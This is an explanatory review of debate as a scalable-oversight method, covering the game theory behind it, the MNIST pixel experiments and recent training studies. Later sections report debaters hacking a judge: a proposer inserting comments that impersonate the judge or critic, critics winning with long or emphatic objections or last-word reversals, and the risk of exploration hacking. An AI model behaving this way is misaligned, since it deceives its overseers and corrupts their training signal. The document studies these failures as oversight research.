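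In the method for random steps, errors too small for the judge to detect can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that if the probabilities of human answers shift by at most ε, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K times ε. The number of human judgements grows as K², so the method saves few judgements once K approaches the square root of T. Even with K = 1, settling one disputed step takes millions of samples of human judgement under the published protocol's constants, although the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

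The larger burden is the written argument, which has to be short enough for the debaters to produce yet detailed enough for a patient person to check in full. A model that writes software would have to document every part so fully that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, points out that an argument a person can check may be too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. In these cases, following one path through a large tree of arguments would have helped most.

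### Putting probabilities on subclaims

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to following a single path but no longer required Bob to find the flaw. Bob, the estimator, first estimates the probability that the main claim is true. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains points in proportion to his error if she is right and loses the same number if she is wrong. Bob's score is the negative of hers.

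The judge checks Bob's estimates only in the last round. Before that, each estimate is compared with what his next set of estimates implies, so he can lose points by contradicting himself. Alice also receives an opening bonus, which is larger on average when Bob's first estimate favours her answer. The rules set the bonus in advance, and it is at most 0.25 in the following example.

Suppose Alice claims that a program works, and that this requires all ten of its modules to be correct. Both debaters know that one module has a bug, but neither knows which. In the older game Bob has to pick a module, so he catches Alice one time in ten. In the new game he gives the program a 0% chance of working and each module a 90% chance of being correct, because exactly one is faulty and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency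 check.

She now picks a module and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the judge finds the module correct, and she gains 0.1. One time in ten the module is the faulty one, and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she says that 90% is too high, each gain becomes a loss and each loss a gain, so the average is still zero. She gets no bonus either, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right. If she had admitted that the program was faulty, she would have earned the full 0.25.

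Bob has to estimate probabilities for combinations of modules because separate probabilities for each module could contradict his first answer. If he treated the modules as independent, a 90% chance that each one works would give the program a 35% chance of working. Alice could then collect points for the difference between 35% and his original 0%.

But a dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a true claim. Suppose all ten modules are correct and he insists that one is faulty. Alice says that 90% is too low and is certain to gain 0.1. She would have gained 0.25 if Bob had told the truth, so he does better by lying.

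Bob would not benefit from lying if the claim needed only six of the ten subclaims to be true. To deny such a claim consistently, he would have to say that at least five subclaims are false, and so give at least one subclaim a probability of 50% or less. Alice would pick that one and gain at least 0.5.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the required property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. When all ten subclaims are true, ρ is 10 if the conclusion needs every one of them and 2 if it needs any six. The example's bonus assumes that ρ is 2. In another example, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that conclusion requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A July 2026 revision corrected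 the definition of stability because the earlier definition had led to an error in the main theorem.

The corrected theorem has two parts. First, if Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can answer all its subclaims correctly, she earns a guaranteed minimum on average by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that holds her average close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. The second part holds even if her arguments are unstable, so Bob can always resist a lie. But the game also rejects true claims whose only feasible arguments are unstable.

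Under the theorem, Bob needs only modestly more computation than Alice, provided the number of subclaims per round, q, is fixed. But the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The reward for honesty also shrinks with each level of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096 of the largest possible reward in the final round. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^5, which is 1,024 here. If Bob challenged subclaims at random in the older game, with ten at each level, it would be 100,000.

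The theorem also does not show how to train Bob. The proof constructs his strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it in practice. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that agents trained on this kind of game fell into degenerate strategies.

Neither game restores the 2018 result for PSPACE. The doubly-efficient game covers questions for which a person with enough patience could check a complete written argument. The prover-estimator game covers questions for which the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof of polynomial length, although the debaters no longer have to write the proof out in full.

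### Stability in real arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments in empirical science and law to be stable because such arguments combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one wrong step can invalidate them, so the researchers suggest asking debaters for proofs that a computer can check. However, the drug example is only a calculation from made-up figures, and the researchers leave open how often practical arguments are stable. There seems to be no published measurement of ρ for a collection of real arguments.

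The closest evidence predates the definition and comes from Barnes and Christiano, who wrote out parts of honest arguments for some of their physics questions. In two cases, they wrote about 30 statements and covered less than half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final statement, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. These arguments look much more like the program that needs all ten modules than the claim that needs any six. But they are a handful of examples from one subject, chosen by researchers who were already studying the problem, so they do not show how common unstable arguments are.

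There is even less evidence for the other conditions. The caffeine example illustrates what K means but doesn't estimate it for an actual review. One game also assumes that the honest debater knows how people would judge each step, and the other assumes that it knows the right answer to every subclaim. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how accurately AI systems can predict human judgement, and they ask whether an approximate prediction would be enough.

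## The 2018 image experiment

For the only experiment in their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues designed a game small enough for a computer to search, so the computation needed for honest play is no obstacle. The game uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits in white on black. Two players see an image hidden from the judge. One claims the correct digit and the other claims a wrong one. They then take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has four or six. They may reveal only pixels that are not black, which are part of the writing. The judge scores the digits from these pixels alone, and the player whose digit scores higher wins.

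In one example, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. The honest player reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes are blank, and the judge chooses 5. Irving and colleagues expected the honest player to have an advantage because an image probably contains more pixels that are convincing evidence for the right digit than for a wrong one.

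### The judge and the players

The judge was a small neural network. The researchers trained one version on six random non-black pixels per image and another on four, then froze both so that the debates could not change the scoring. Training the judge on the debates would have required giving it the right answers, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

The judge identified the digit correctly only 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. It also treated every set of pixels as a random sample, although in a debate one player picks half of them to mislead it.

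The players needed no training. A program chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo Zero had combined with a trained network. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations, called rollouts, and used the judge to score the result of each. It favored moves that had scored well in earlier rollouts, with a bonus for moves it had rarely tried. Then it made the move it had tried most often.

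Ten thousand rollouts cannot cover every possible game. An image with 100 non-black pixels allows about 858 billion sequences of six moves. But with two moves left, only 9,120 sequences remain, so the search can examine most of them. The program could also test its moves on the actual judge and image. This setup comes close to the theorem's assumption that debaters play optimally and know how the judge behaves. The experiment doesn't show whether training could produce players this good.

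### What the scores compare

Irving and colleagues tried two rules. Under one, the liar had to name a digit in advance, and the judge compared only the two claimed digits. Under the other, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge scored any wrong digit highest.

| Pixels | First to move | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, lie not fixed | Honest player wins, lie fixed |
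|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest player | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's main result is a rise in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The before and after figures measure slightly different things. On random pixels, the judge is right only if the correct digit outscores all nine others on a single set of pixels. The same test applies when the lie is not fixed, except that the players choose the pixels. The like-for-like gain from debate is therefore smaller, from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four.

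When the lie is fixed, the program plays nine separate games for each image, one for each possible lie, and the liar wins the image if any of the nine succeeds. The correct digit faces one rival at a time, and the honest player can choose different pixels against each. A judge who tossed a coin would get all nine games right on only one image in 512, so the high scores do not come from having just two options. But because the researchers did not report how well random pixels would do under the nine-game rule, the experiment doesn't show how much of the further rise to 88.9% comes from skilful play and how much from the format.

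Counting the liar's best result in nine games also magnifies errors in the search, because the honest player loses the image if it makes a mistake in any one game. To reduce this effect, the researchers averaged three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player won 87.7% of images with six pixels and 83.8% with four. Averaging changed the results only slightly, but the change shows that play was only approximately optimal.

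Requiring the liar to commit to a wrong digit at the start helps the honest player. Otherwise, the liar could begin with pixels that fit several wrong digits and choose one after seeing the honest player's replies. A short debate can settle a question only if each side keeps its claim fixed long enough for the other to attack it. For the same reason, Alice is not allowed to switch from Alaska to Hawaii in the vacation debate.

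### Moving second, and lying about eights

The honest player did better in every condition when the liar moved first. The second player reveals the last pixel, and so can choose it knowing all the others. Irving and colleagues add that if the first player had a winning strategy, the second could use the same strategy by ignoring the opponent's latest move each time.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model inspired by the digit game, in which players take turns revealing true facts about the world. They proved that moving second never hurts in this model, and suggested that if reversing the order of play changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. By that standard, fixing the lie is a large improvement, since reversing the order changes the honest player's win rate by about 3 percentage points when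 the lie is fixed and by 14 to 17 points when it is not.

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but in debates most successful lies claimed an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the ban on revealing black pixels was responsible. Much of a 5 lies where an 8 would also have ink, so its white pixels do little to rule out an 8. The best evidence against an 8 is a black pixel where its stroke should be, which the honest player could not show.

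Kovařík and Carey describe a related problem, in which one side needs more evidence than the rules let it reveal. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on. Each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each player may reveal three facts. If all ten are on, the honest player can show three of them, while the liar reveals facts about something else. The judge then puts the chance that the other seven are on at 1 in 128, so the true answer loses even though every revealed fact is true.

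With six pixels and a fixed lie, the liar won on 11.1% of the images. On those images, a player free to choose its claim would have done better to lie to this judge. The experiment is evidence that honesty can be the winning strategy most of the time under nearly optimal play, even with an imperfect judge. It also shows that good players will find the cases where the judge is wrong.

### Debate against a single adviser

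*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) compares debate with consultancy, which the 2018 experiment did not do, in a version of the game that a computer can solve exactly. Each image has 36 cells, and the judge sees four of them. The first player picks whichever label is easiest to defend, and the second tries only to lower the judge's confidence in it. These roles are closer to those in the theorem, where Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. *My personal research agenda version 1* (2026) argues that the original digit game departs from that form.

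No player in this version is required to tell the truth or to lie, so success is measured by how often the first player chooses the correct label. The 2018 experiment measured the honest player's win rate instead. The judge is again a network trained on random selections and then frozen.

| | Handwritten digits | Items of clothing | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with one random set of four cells | 60.6% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
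| One adviser, no opponent | 90.4% | 72.6% | 40.9% |
| Debate, four turns | 95.3% | 79.6% | 47.8% |
| Judge's scores averaged over every set of four cells | 93.5% | 79.4% | 49.1% |
| Same kind of network with the whole image | 99.2% | 90.5% | 70.9% |

Debate beat the single adviser on all three collections. An unopposed adviser can search for the rare set of cells that makes the judge confident in a wrong label, and an opponent who picks half the cells can prevent this. But averaging the judge's scores over all 58,905 possible sets did about as well as debate, without any players choosing the evidence. This suggests that adding an opponent did little beyond protecting the judge from manipulation. Averaging works here because random parts of these images usually indicate the right label. It would be much less useful for a question about a book, because a few random lines seldom contain the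 answer.

Debate's advantage over the adviser also disappeared when the judge was trained on the cells that players chose. On digits, when the judge saw the players' claims as well as the cells, the adviser chose the right label 94.4% of the time and the best version of debate did so 94.1% of the time. Debate may therefore have succeeded with a frozen judge partly because it compensated for the fact that the judge had not been trained on selected evidence.

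### Cat or dog

After the opening claim, players in the digit game can only reveal pixels, which are accurate whichever player picks them. Kovařík and Carey regard the lack of further claims as a serious omission, because much of debate's promise comes from broader claims that commit a player to something. For example, if one player says a brown patch is a dog's ear, the opponent can look for a part of the picture that contradicts this.

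Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play a debate game about a photograph of a cat or a dog. Two players see the photograph, and one of them has to lie about which animal it shows. They can say anything to the judge and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each player may also reveal one pixel, the only information in the game that cannot be false.

Suppose the picture shows a cat, and Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim that the picture shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits the first one, and the dispute narrows to a pixel that Alice can reveal.

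Each player can reveal only one pixel, but the judge can also learn from claims about pixels that stay hidden. If Alice states the colour of a pixel and Bob knows that she is wrong, he can reveal it and win, so his silence counts as agreement. This resembles the prime-counting debate, where the judge checks one number at the end of a long series of claims. However, a pixel cannot settle every dispute, because the players may agree that a spot is dark but disagree about whether it is a nose or a patch of fur.

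When people at OpenAI played the game informally, the honest player usually won, but the researchers published no win rates and left a formal experiment to future work. People find it hard to invent a consistent picture quickly, so the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that a judge could easily ruin the game by asking both players to name as many details as they can in 15 seconds, because the honest player can read them off the photograph while the liar has to make them up. An AI system might have no trouble inventing details that quickly, so Irving and Askell were wary of running a full version without more careful design.

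### Knowing more and thinking better

In both games, the debaters have information the judge lacks, which Irving and colleagues describe as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The hidden image stands for more information than a person could take in, and each pixel stands for a point in an argument. Some real questions are similar. For example, debaters might argue about whether an enormous picture of the sky supports a theory about the early universe, and show the judge only small regions of it.

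But the judge's difficulty in the digit game comes from the hidden image, not from a hard computation. If the judge could see the image, it would hardly need help, as the 99.2% accuracy of a similar network shows. In the prime-counting debate, the judge can see everything but lacks the time to work out the answer. Only the answer itself, or other results that take work to obtain, would spare it that work.

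The moves also differ, because a player who reveals a pixel shows the judge something true, whereas Alice's figures in the prime-counting debate may be false. The digit game tests whether a liar can mislead the judge by choosing which true facts to reveal. The proof of the PSPACE theorem requires that an opponent can expose a false step in a chain of reasoning, which the game does not test.

The honest player also doesn't face the difficulties that arise in long computations. Anyone who sees the image knows the digit at a glance, and a modest search finds good pixels to reveal. Neither debater needs information that they can't find, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

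*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* suggests that debate might help more on problems that are hard to compute than on problems where the judge merely lacks evidence. A judge with unlimited computing power who saw only part of the evidence would not need the debaters' arguments, because it could work them out from that evidence. Arguments save work for a judge whose computing power is limited. The post reports a first test of whether messages help, in which players could attach a one-bit symbol to each cell they revealed. Accuracy barely changed, and the players used the symbols mostly to repeat a claim that the judge could already see.

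The same limit applies to the later experiments with hidden texts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the judge in these experiments lacks decisive evidence.

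## Whether training reaches optimal play

Debates in ordinary language allow far too many replies for the kind of search that worked in the digit game, so developers must rely on training to produce good play. This raises the questions of whether the game has an equilibrium that real models could play, whether training can find it, and how anyone would know if it had.

### Equilibria between models

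A debate with limits on the number and length of its messages is a finite game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Such a debate therefore has an equilibrium, but it may require strategies that no feasible model could carry out.

Irving and colleagues touch on this in a footnote explaining why they refer to equilibria as well as optimal play. When debaters take turns and see everything said so far, each position has a best move, which an unlimited debater can find by working backwards from the end of the debate. A model of limited size may be unable to tell some positions apart, so it has to treat them alike, much as a card player has to act without seeing the opponent's hand. In such games, the best strategy often involves randomness.

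*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore defines the equilibrium over the models' weights. Neither debater could raise its average payoff across all debates by having different weights. To show that a system plays the game well, a developer would have to defend three claims:

1. Some pair of models with realistic computing power is close to a global equilibrium, in which no change to either model would help it much.
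2. Training has reached a local equilibrium, in which small changes no longer help.
3. That local equilibrium is close to a global one.

The sketch requires a mathematical proof for the first claim. The prover-estimator theorem only partly meets this requirement, because nobody can run the strategy it constructs for Bob. The second and third claims concern training, which the theorems about debate barely cover.

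### Learning in circles

Irving and colleagues worried that honest debaters would get out of practice at exposing lies and then lose to a new liar. A very small game shows how play can cycle even though each player always responds well to the other.

Suppose Alice has to hide a false step in either the first or the second half of an argument, and Bob has time to check only one half. At equilibrium, each picks a half at random, and Bob catches her half the time. Suppose instead that they take turns adopting the best reply to the other's current choice. Alice hides the step in the first half, so Bob checks the first half. Alice moves it to the second half, Bob follows, and she moves it back. Each change helps the player who makes it against the opponent's current choice, but both players keep switching forever.

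Their average play does match the equilibrium, because over a full cycle Alice uses each half equally often and Bob checks each half equally often. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea using regret. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned over a series of games and what the player actually earned. In the cycle, Bob catches Alice in half the games. He would have done equally well by always checking either half, so his regret is zero, and so is hers.

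If both players have low regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. Suppose Alice's average payoff is v and each player's average regret is at most ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned Alice more than v + ε against Bob's average strategy, and no fixed strategy of Bob's would have held her below v − ε against hers. So if both use their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching.

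The difficulty is the number of possible messages. A message of 1,000 bits can take 2^1,000 forms, and standard methods for keeping regret low need time that grows with that number. Chen and colleagues therefore give each player an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Earlier work had proved that an exact oracle is not enough for an efficient method, but one that adds random noise to each option's past score before choosing the best is enough, partly because noise makes the player harder to predict. With payoffs between 0 and 1, average regret after T games then shrinks in proportion to √(ln N / T), where N is the number of possible messages. Ignoring the constant factor, 1,000-bit messages would take about seven million games to reach an average regret of 0.01.

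This result assumes that much of the problem of training is already solved. It counts each call to the oracle as a single step, even though finding the best of 2^1,000 messages is the hard part of debating. Nobody has shown that a language model trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, behaves like the oracle. The guarantee also applies to play averaged over the whole series of games, whereas developers normally deploy one version of a model.

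Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 debated 100 reading-comprehension questions before a judge who could not see the text. They added noise by sampling the debaters' words more randomly and by distorting the judge's scores that the debaters saw between rounds. With both kinds of noise together, the judge chose the right answer more often than without noise (one-tailed p = 0.045). This was the best result of three variants, so the evidence is weak. The debaters did not learn, so the experiment could not show whether play converges.

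*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* gives another reason, which it calls weak, to hope that training reaches optimal play. When a game is small enough to write out as a table and one player commits to a strategy first, a computer can find the equilibrium in polynomial time. Debate is far too large to write out as a table, and the paper says that models may need very large trees of argument to express what they know from experience.

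### What a stable win rate leaves open

Developers can easily track how often each side wins during self-play, but a steady win rate doesn't prove that the debaters have reached an equilibrium. Both may be improving at the same pace. They may be cycling through the same strategies, as in the hiding game, where Bob wins half of every cycle. Or both may have stopped learning while still playing badly.

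Suppose Alice puts the false step in the first half 70% of the time, and Bob checks each half equally often. He catches her in 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50% of games, which is also the equilibrium rate. But if he always checked the first half, he would catch her 70% of the time. Debaters can therefore have the equilibrium win rate without playing optimally, because one of them could win more often by switching strategies.

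The safety case sketch accepts diminishing returns from further training and reasonable-looking outputs as evidence of a local equilibrium, but requires more evidence to treat that equilibrium as global. Its main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might hold back a strong counterargument in every debate. Developers would need evidence that the models are not missing large rewards in this way. The sketch says nobody knows how to get such evidence reliably and calls this "a major gap".

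One test it proposes is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward drops sharply, she was not playing well enough, just as further training would expose an Alice who favours the first half. If her reward stays steady, that is evidence that she plays well, but Bob may have missed a winning reply.

### Early attempts at training

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues first trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself about short stories that the judge could not read. At each of its turns, one debater produced two speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each speech and recorded the judge's final confidence in that side. They then trained the model to favour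 the speech that led to higher confidence. Two rounds of this training used about 15,000 pairs of speeches.

To measure progress, the researchers held a tournament between versions of the model saved at different points in training. The model that had only imitated transcripts won 31% of its debates, and the fully trained one won 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during that training. When the researchers trained single consultants to persuade the judge, accuracy did not improve.

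The tournament shows that training made the model better at winning, but it doesn't measure how far the model remained from optimal play. Every opponent came from the same training run, and an equally small model with a different approach might have beaten them all. There was also little sign that the debaters were winning by refuting each other. The judge's accuracy averaged 77% with debate and 75% with speeches by two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. The clearest change was in the use of evidence, with the trained debaters quoting almost twice as many words from the story.

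Guan and Hou attempted the more complicated prover-estimator game, in which one debater divides a claim into subclaims and the other estimates their probabilities. They report that the debaters settled into degenerate strategies, and conclude that a game may have good equilibria and still be impossible to learn through training. Their measurements support a weaker conclusion because the main experiment was small. Both debaters had 1 billion parameters, training lasted at most 100 iterations, and the prover's weights changed only on every fifth iteration, or at most about 20 times.

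Those updates had almost no effect. The prover's output probabilities stayed close to the original model's, and its average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou say that an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%. In a transcript from a larger model with 3 billion parameters, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, trained for 120 iterations over four days without clear improvement.

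Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but they list small models and limited computing power among its likely causes. The experiment shows that it is hard to get small models to start learning this game. The debaters hardly learned at all, so the experiment does not show where training would lead if they learned to play.

### Choosing the best of many arguments

Researchers can study strong play with fewer resources by using best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They generate many arguments and select those that the judge scores highest. In 2026 a team at the research group Arcadia Alignment applied this method to both sides of a debate. One debater proposed a solution to a problem, a critic attacked it, and in some versions the first debater replied.

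The main experiment used 28 questions, which were programming problems, visual puzzles with coloured grids, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The team chose questions that the debater model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually got wrong but sometimes got right. For each question, the debater generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, served as the judge and estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

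The team worked through these arguments backwards from the last move. It first calculated how the judge would score each solution against a critic who picks the most damaging of m critiques, then which solution a proposer would choose from n, given those scores. Best-of-n selects the solution ranked r-th from the bottom among N with probability (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. By varying n and m, the team could strengthen one debater while holding the other fixed.

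On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. But strengthening the critic by letting it choose from ten critiques, instead of taking one at random, brought no significant further gain on any of the three sets. A second set of 30 questions, selected less strictly, gave a similar result.

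Arcadia Alignment describes its evidence as inconclusive on whether a critic must play well for debate to work. The estimates become noisier as selection becomes stricter, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The questions may also have been too easy, since an ordinary critique often raised accuracy close to its ceiling. The stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly because it was more likely to produce a numerical counterexample. On another problem, where even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, strengthening the critic reduced accuracy. According to a follow-up comment, extra critiques helped mainly when the team averaged the judge's scores over them, and picking the most damaging critique added little except on programming problems with replies.

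One of the published examples also shows that this selection can favour a critique whose calculation is wrong. The problem asks how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. A program used a formula that someone could have guessed from a single worked case. For a network with a centre and two end points, the formula gives 6. One critique also calculated 6 but called the match a coincidence, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. Another critique claimed that the right number was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The right number is 5, because the walker reaches one end in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The judge was therefore right to reject the program, although the second critique's number was also wrong.

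Best-of-N is also a limited substitute for training because it can only select from arguments the model already produces, while training can gradually make rare arguments common and lead to new ones. It also treats each question separately, so it cannot reveal habits that help on every question, such as a phrase that always impresses the judge. A much larger experiment at Google DeepMind found such habits.

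### Training against a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most substantial test so far of debate as a training method. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's judgments of the answers serve as the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Unlike Kenton's 2024 study of weak judges, the 2026 study changed the debaters' weights.

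A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, with different instructions for each. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob criticised her solution. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. It could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The debater model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so its advantage over the judge came from greater capability, not from access to hidden text.

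The judge gave eight separate verdicts per debate on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Both debaters could reason privately before writing, but Bob's visible critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. The researchers used the true answers to measure the results but not in debate training. They compared debate with two alternatives, one in which the judge read Alice's solution without a critique and one in which the true answers supplied the reward.

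| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% | accuracy falls while reward keeps rising |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% | accuracy stays near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened afterwards. Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments posing as the judge or as Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and later in almost all of them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, this behaviour did not take hold, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

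The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares verdicts with the truth on a scale from −1 to 1. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because a judge who accepts every answer is 75% accurate if 75% of Alice's answers are right. Such a judge does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so its correlation counts as zero. The correlation fell steadily during training without a critic, but stayed level for much longer with one. The longer level period matters for questions without known answers, because developers cannot then see when accuracy has peaked and stop training in time.

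For debate, the researchers set the learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice, so slower learning may explain part of the delay before any hacking. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but notes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It also pools three runs without a critic and four debate runs with different settings, though the researchers checked that the debate runs had similar peaks. There is only one run with true answers.

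Their preliminary runs with an untrained critic did no better than runs with no critic, which seems to conflict with the best-of-N result. The difference may be explained by how strongly Alice is optimized against the critic. Picking one solution from ten or twenty gives her little chance to exploit a fixed critic. Over a long training run, she can learn what that critic tends to miss, unless the critic is trained too.

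### Signs that play had settled

To test whether learning had stabilised, Kenton and colleagues saved versions of the model during training and played them against opponents from 5% of the training run earlier and later. If later versions of Alice beat the same Bob more often, Alice is still improving. The researchers did not rely on a steady win rate, because both debaters could be changing their strategies at once.

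Later versions of Alice did better against a given Bob for about the first 40% of training, and later versions of Bob did better against a given Alice for roughly the first 25%. After those points, neither pattern was consistent, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. Accuracy on new problems also levelled off about 40% of the way through training.

This is the most direct evidence so far on the 2018 worry about cycles. In the hiding game, each player's next strategy always beats the opponent's current one, so the same comparison would reveal the cycle. But the test covered only neighbouring versions from runs with a 100-word limit. It did not check whether the final Bob could still beat an early Alice. Bob could lose the ability to expose an old trick and still pass, as long as Alice had stopped using that trick. The paper also does not report training a new opponent against the final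 Alice, which the safety case sketch proposes.

In some runs, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes revealed that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at a level similar to that of an Alice with normal instructions. Bob's instructions also mattered little. Under the same rewards, he learned to attack whether he was told to confirm correct solutions or to argue against every solution. These results suggest that training can recover fairly easily from a bad starting point. However, an instruction is fairly easy to override, because the underlying model could already solve many of the problems. A model that had learned to deceive during training, rather than being instructed to, might be harder to correct.

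Play also appears to have settled short of the model's best. Bob's reward stopped rising early, so the researchers tested whether he had reached the limit of his ability. They froze Alice and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The model could therefore often classify a solution correctly without being able to persuade the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its verdict.

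Alice could also have improved, since the same model reached 77.3% accuracy when it was rewarded according to the true answers. But a more accurate Alice might not have won more debates, because she still had to convince this judge. Kenton and colleagues say they do not know why accuracy under debate levelled off where it did. Their measurements are consistent with a local equilibrium some way from the best one, but also with two debaters who had run out of useful feedback.

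### When the critic wins too easily

The word limit on Bob was essential. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They attribute Bob's advantage to the order of play, because Alice has to write a solution that will survive any critique, and Bob can then fit his critique to that solution.

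Some of Bob's critiques pointed to steps that Alice had skipped. But even with the limit, others complained about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real, and these complaints occasionally won him some of the judge's eight votes. He also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that her errors were catastrophic. The paper concludes that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

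Kenton and colleagues compare their project with a concurrent one that also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The concurrent project used Qwen3-30B as its debater model and easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why that team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Accuracy rose during training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, and the critic learned to make harsh objections that persuaded the judge without identifying a real mistake. In the longest debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and condemned it in the final message, when the proposer could no longer reply.

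Accuracy could rise while the judge was getting worse because, as Arcadia Alignment points out, the judge's verdicts only have to be informative on average. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions then get no reward, but a correct solution is still five times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training continues to favour correctness. If the critic became persuasive enough to win every time, that difference would disappear and the proposer could no longer learn from the verdicts.

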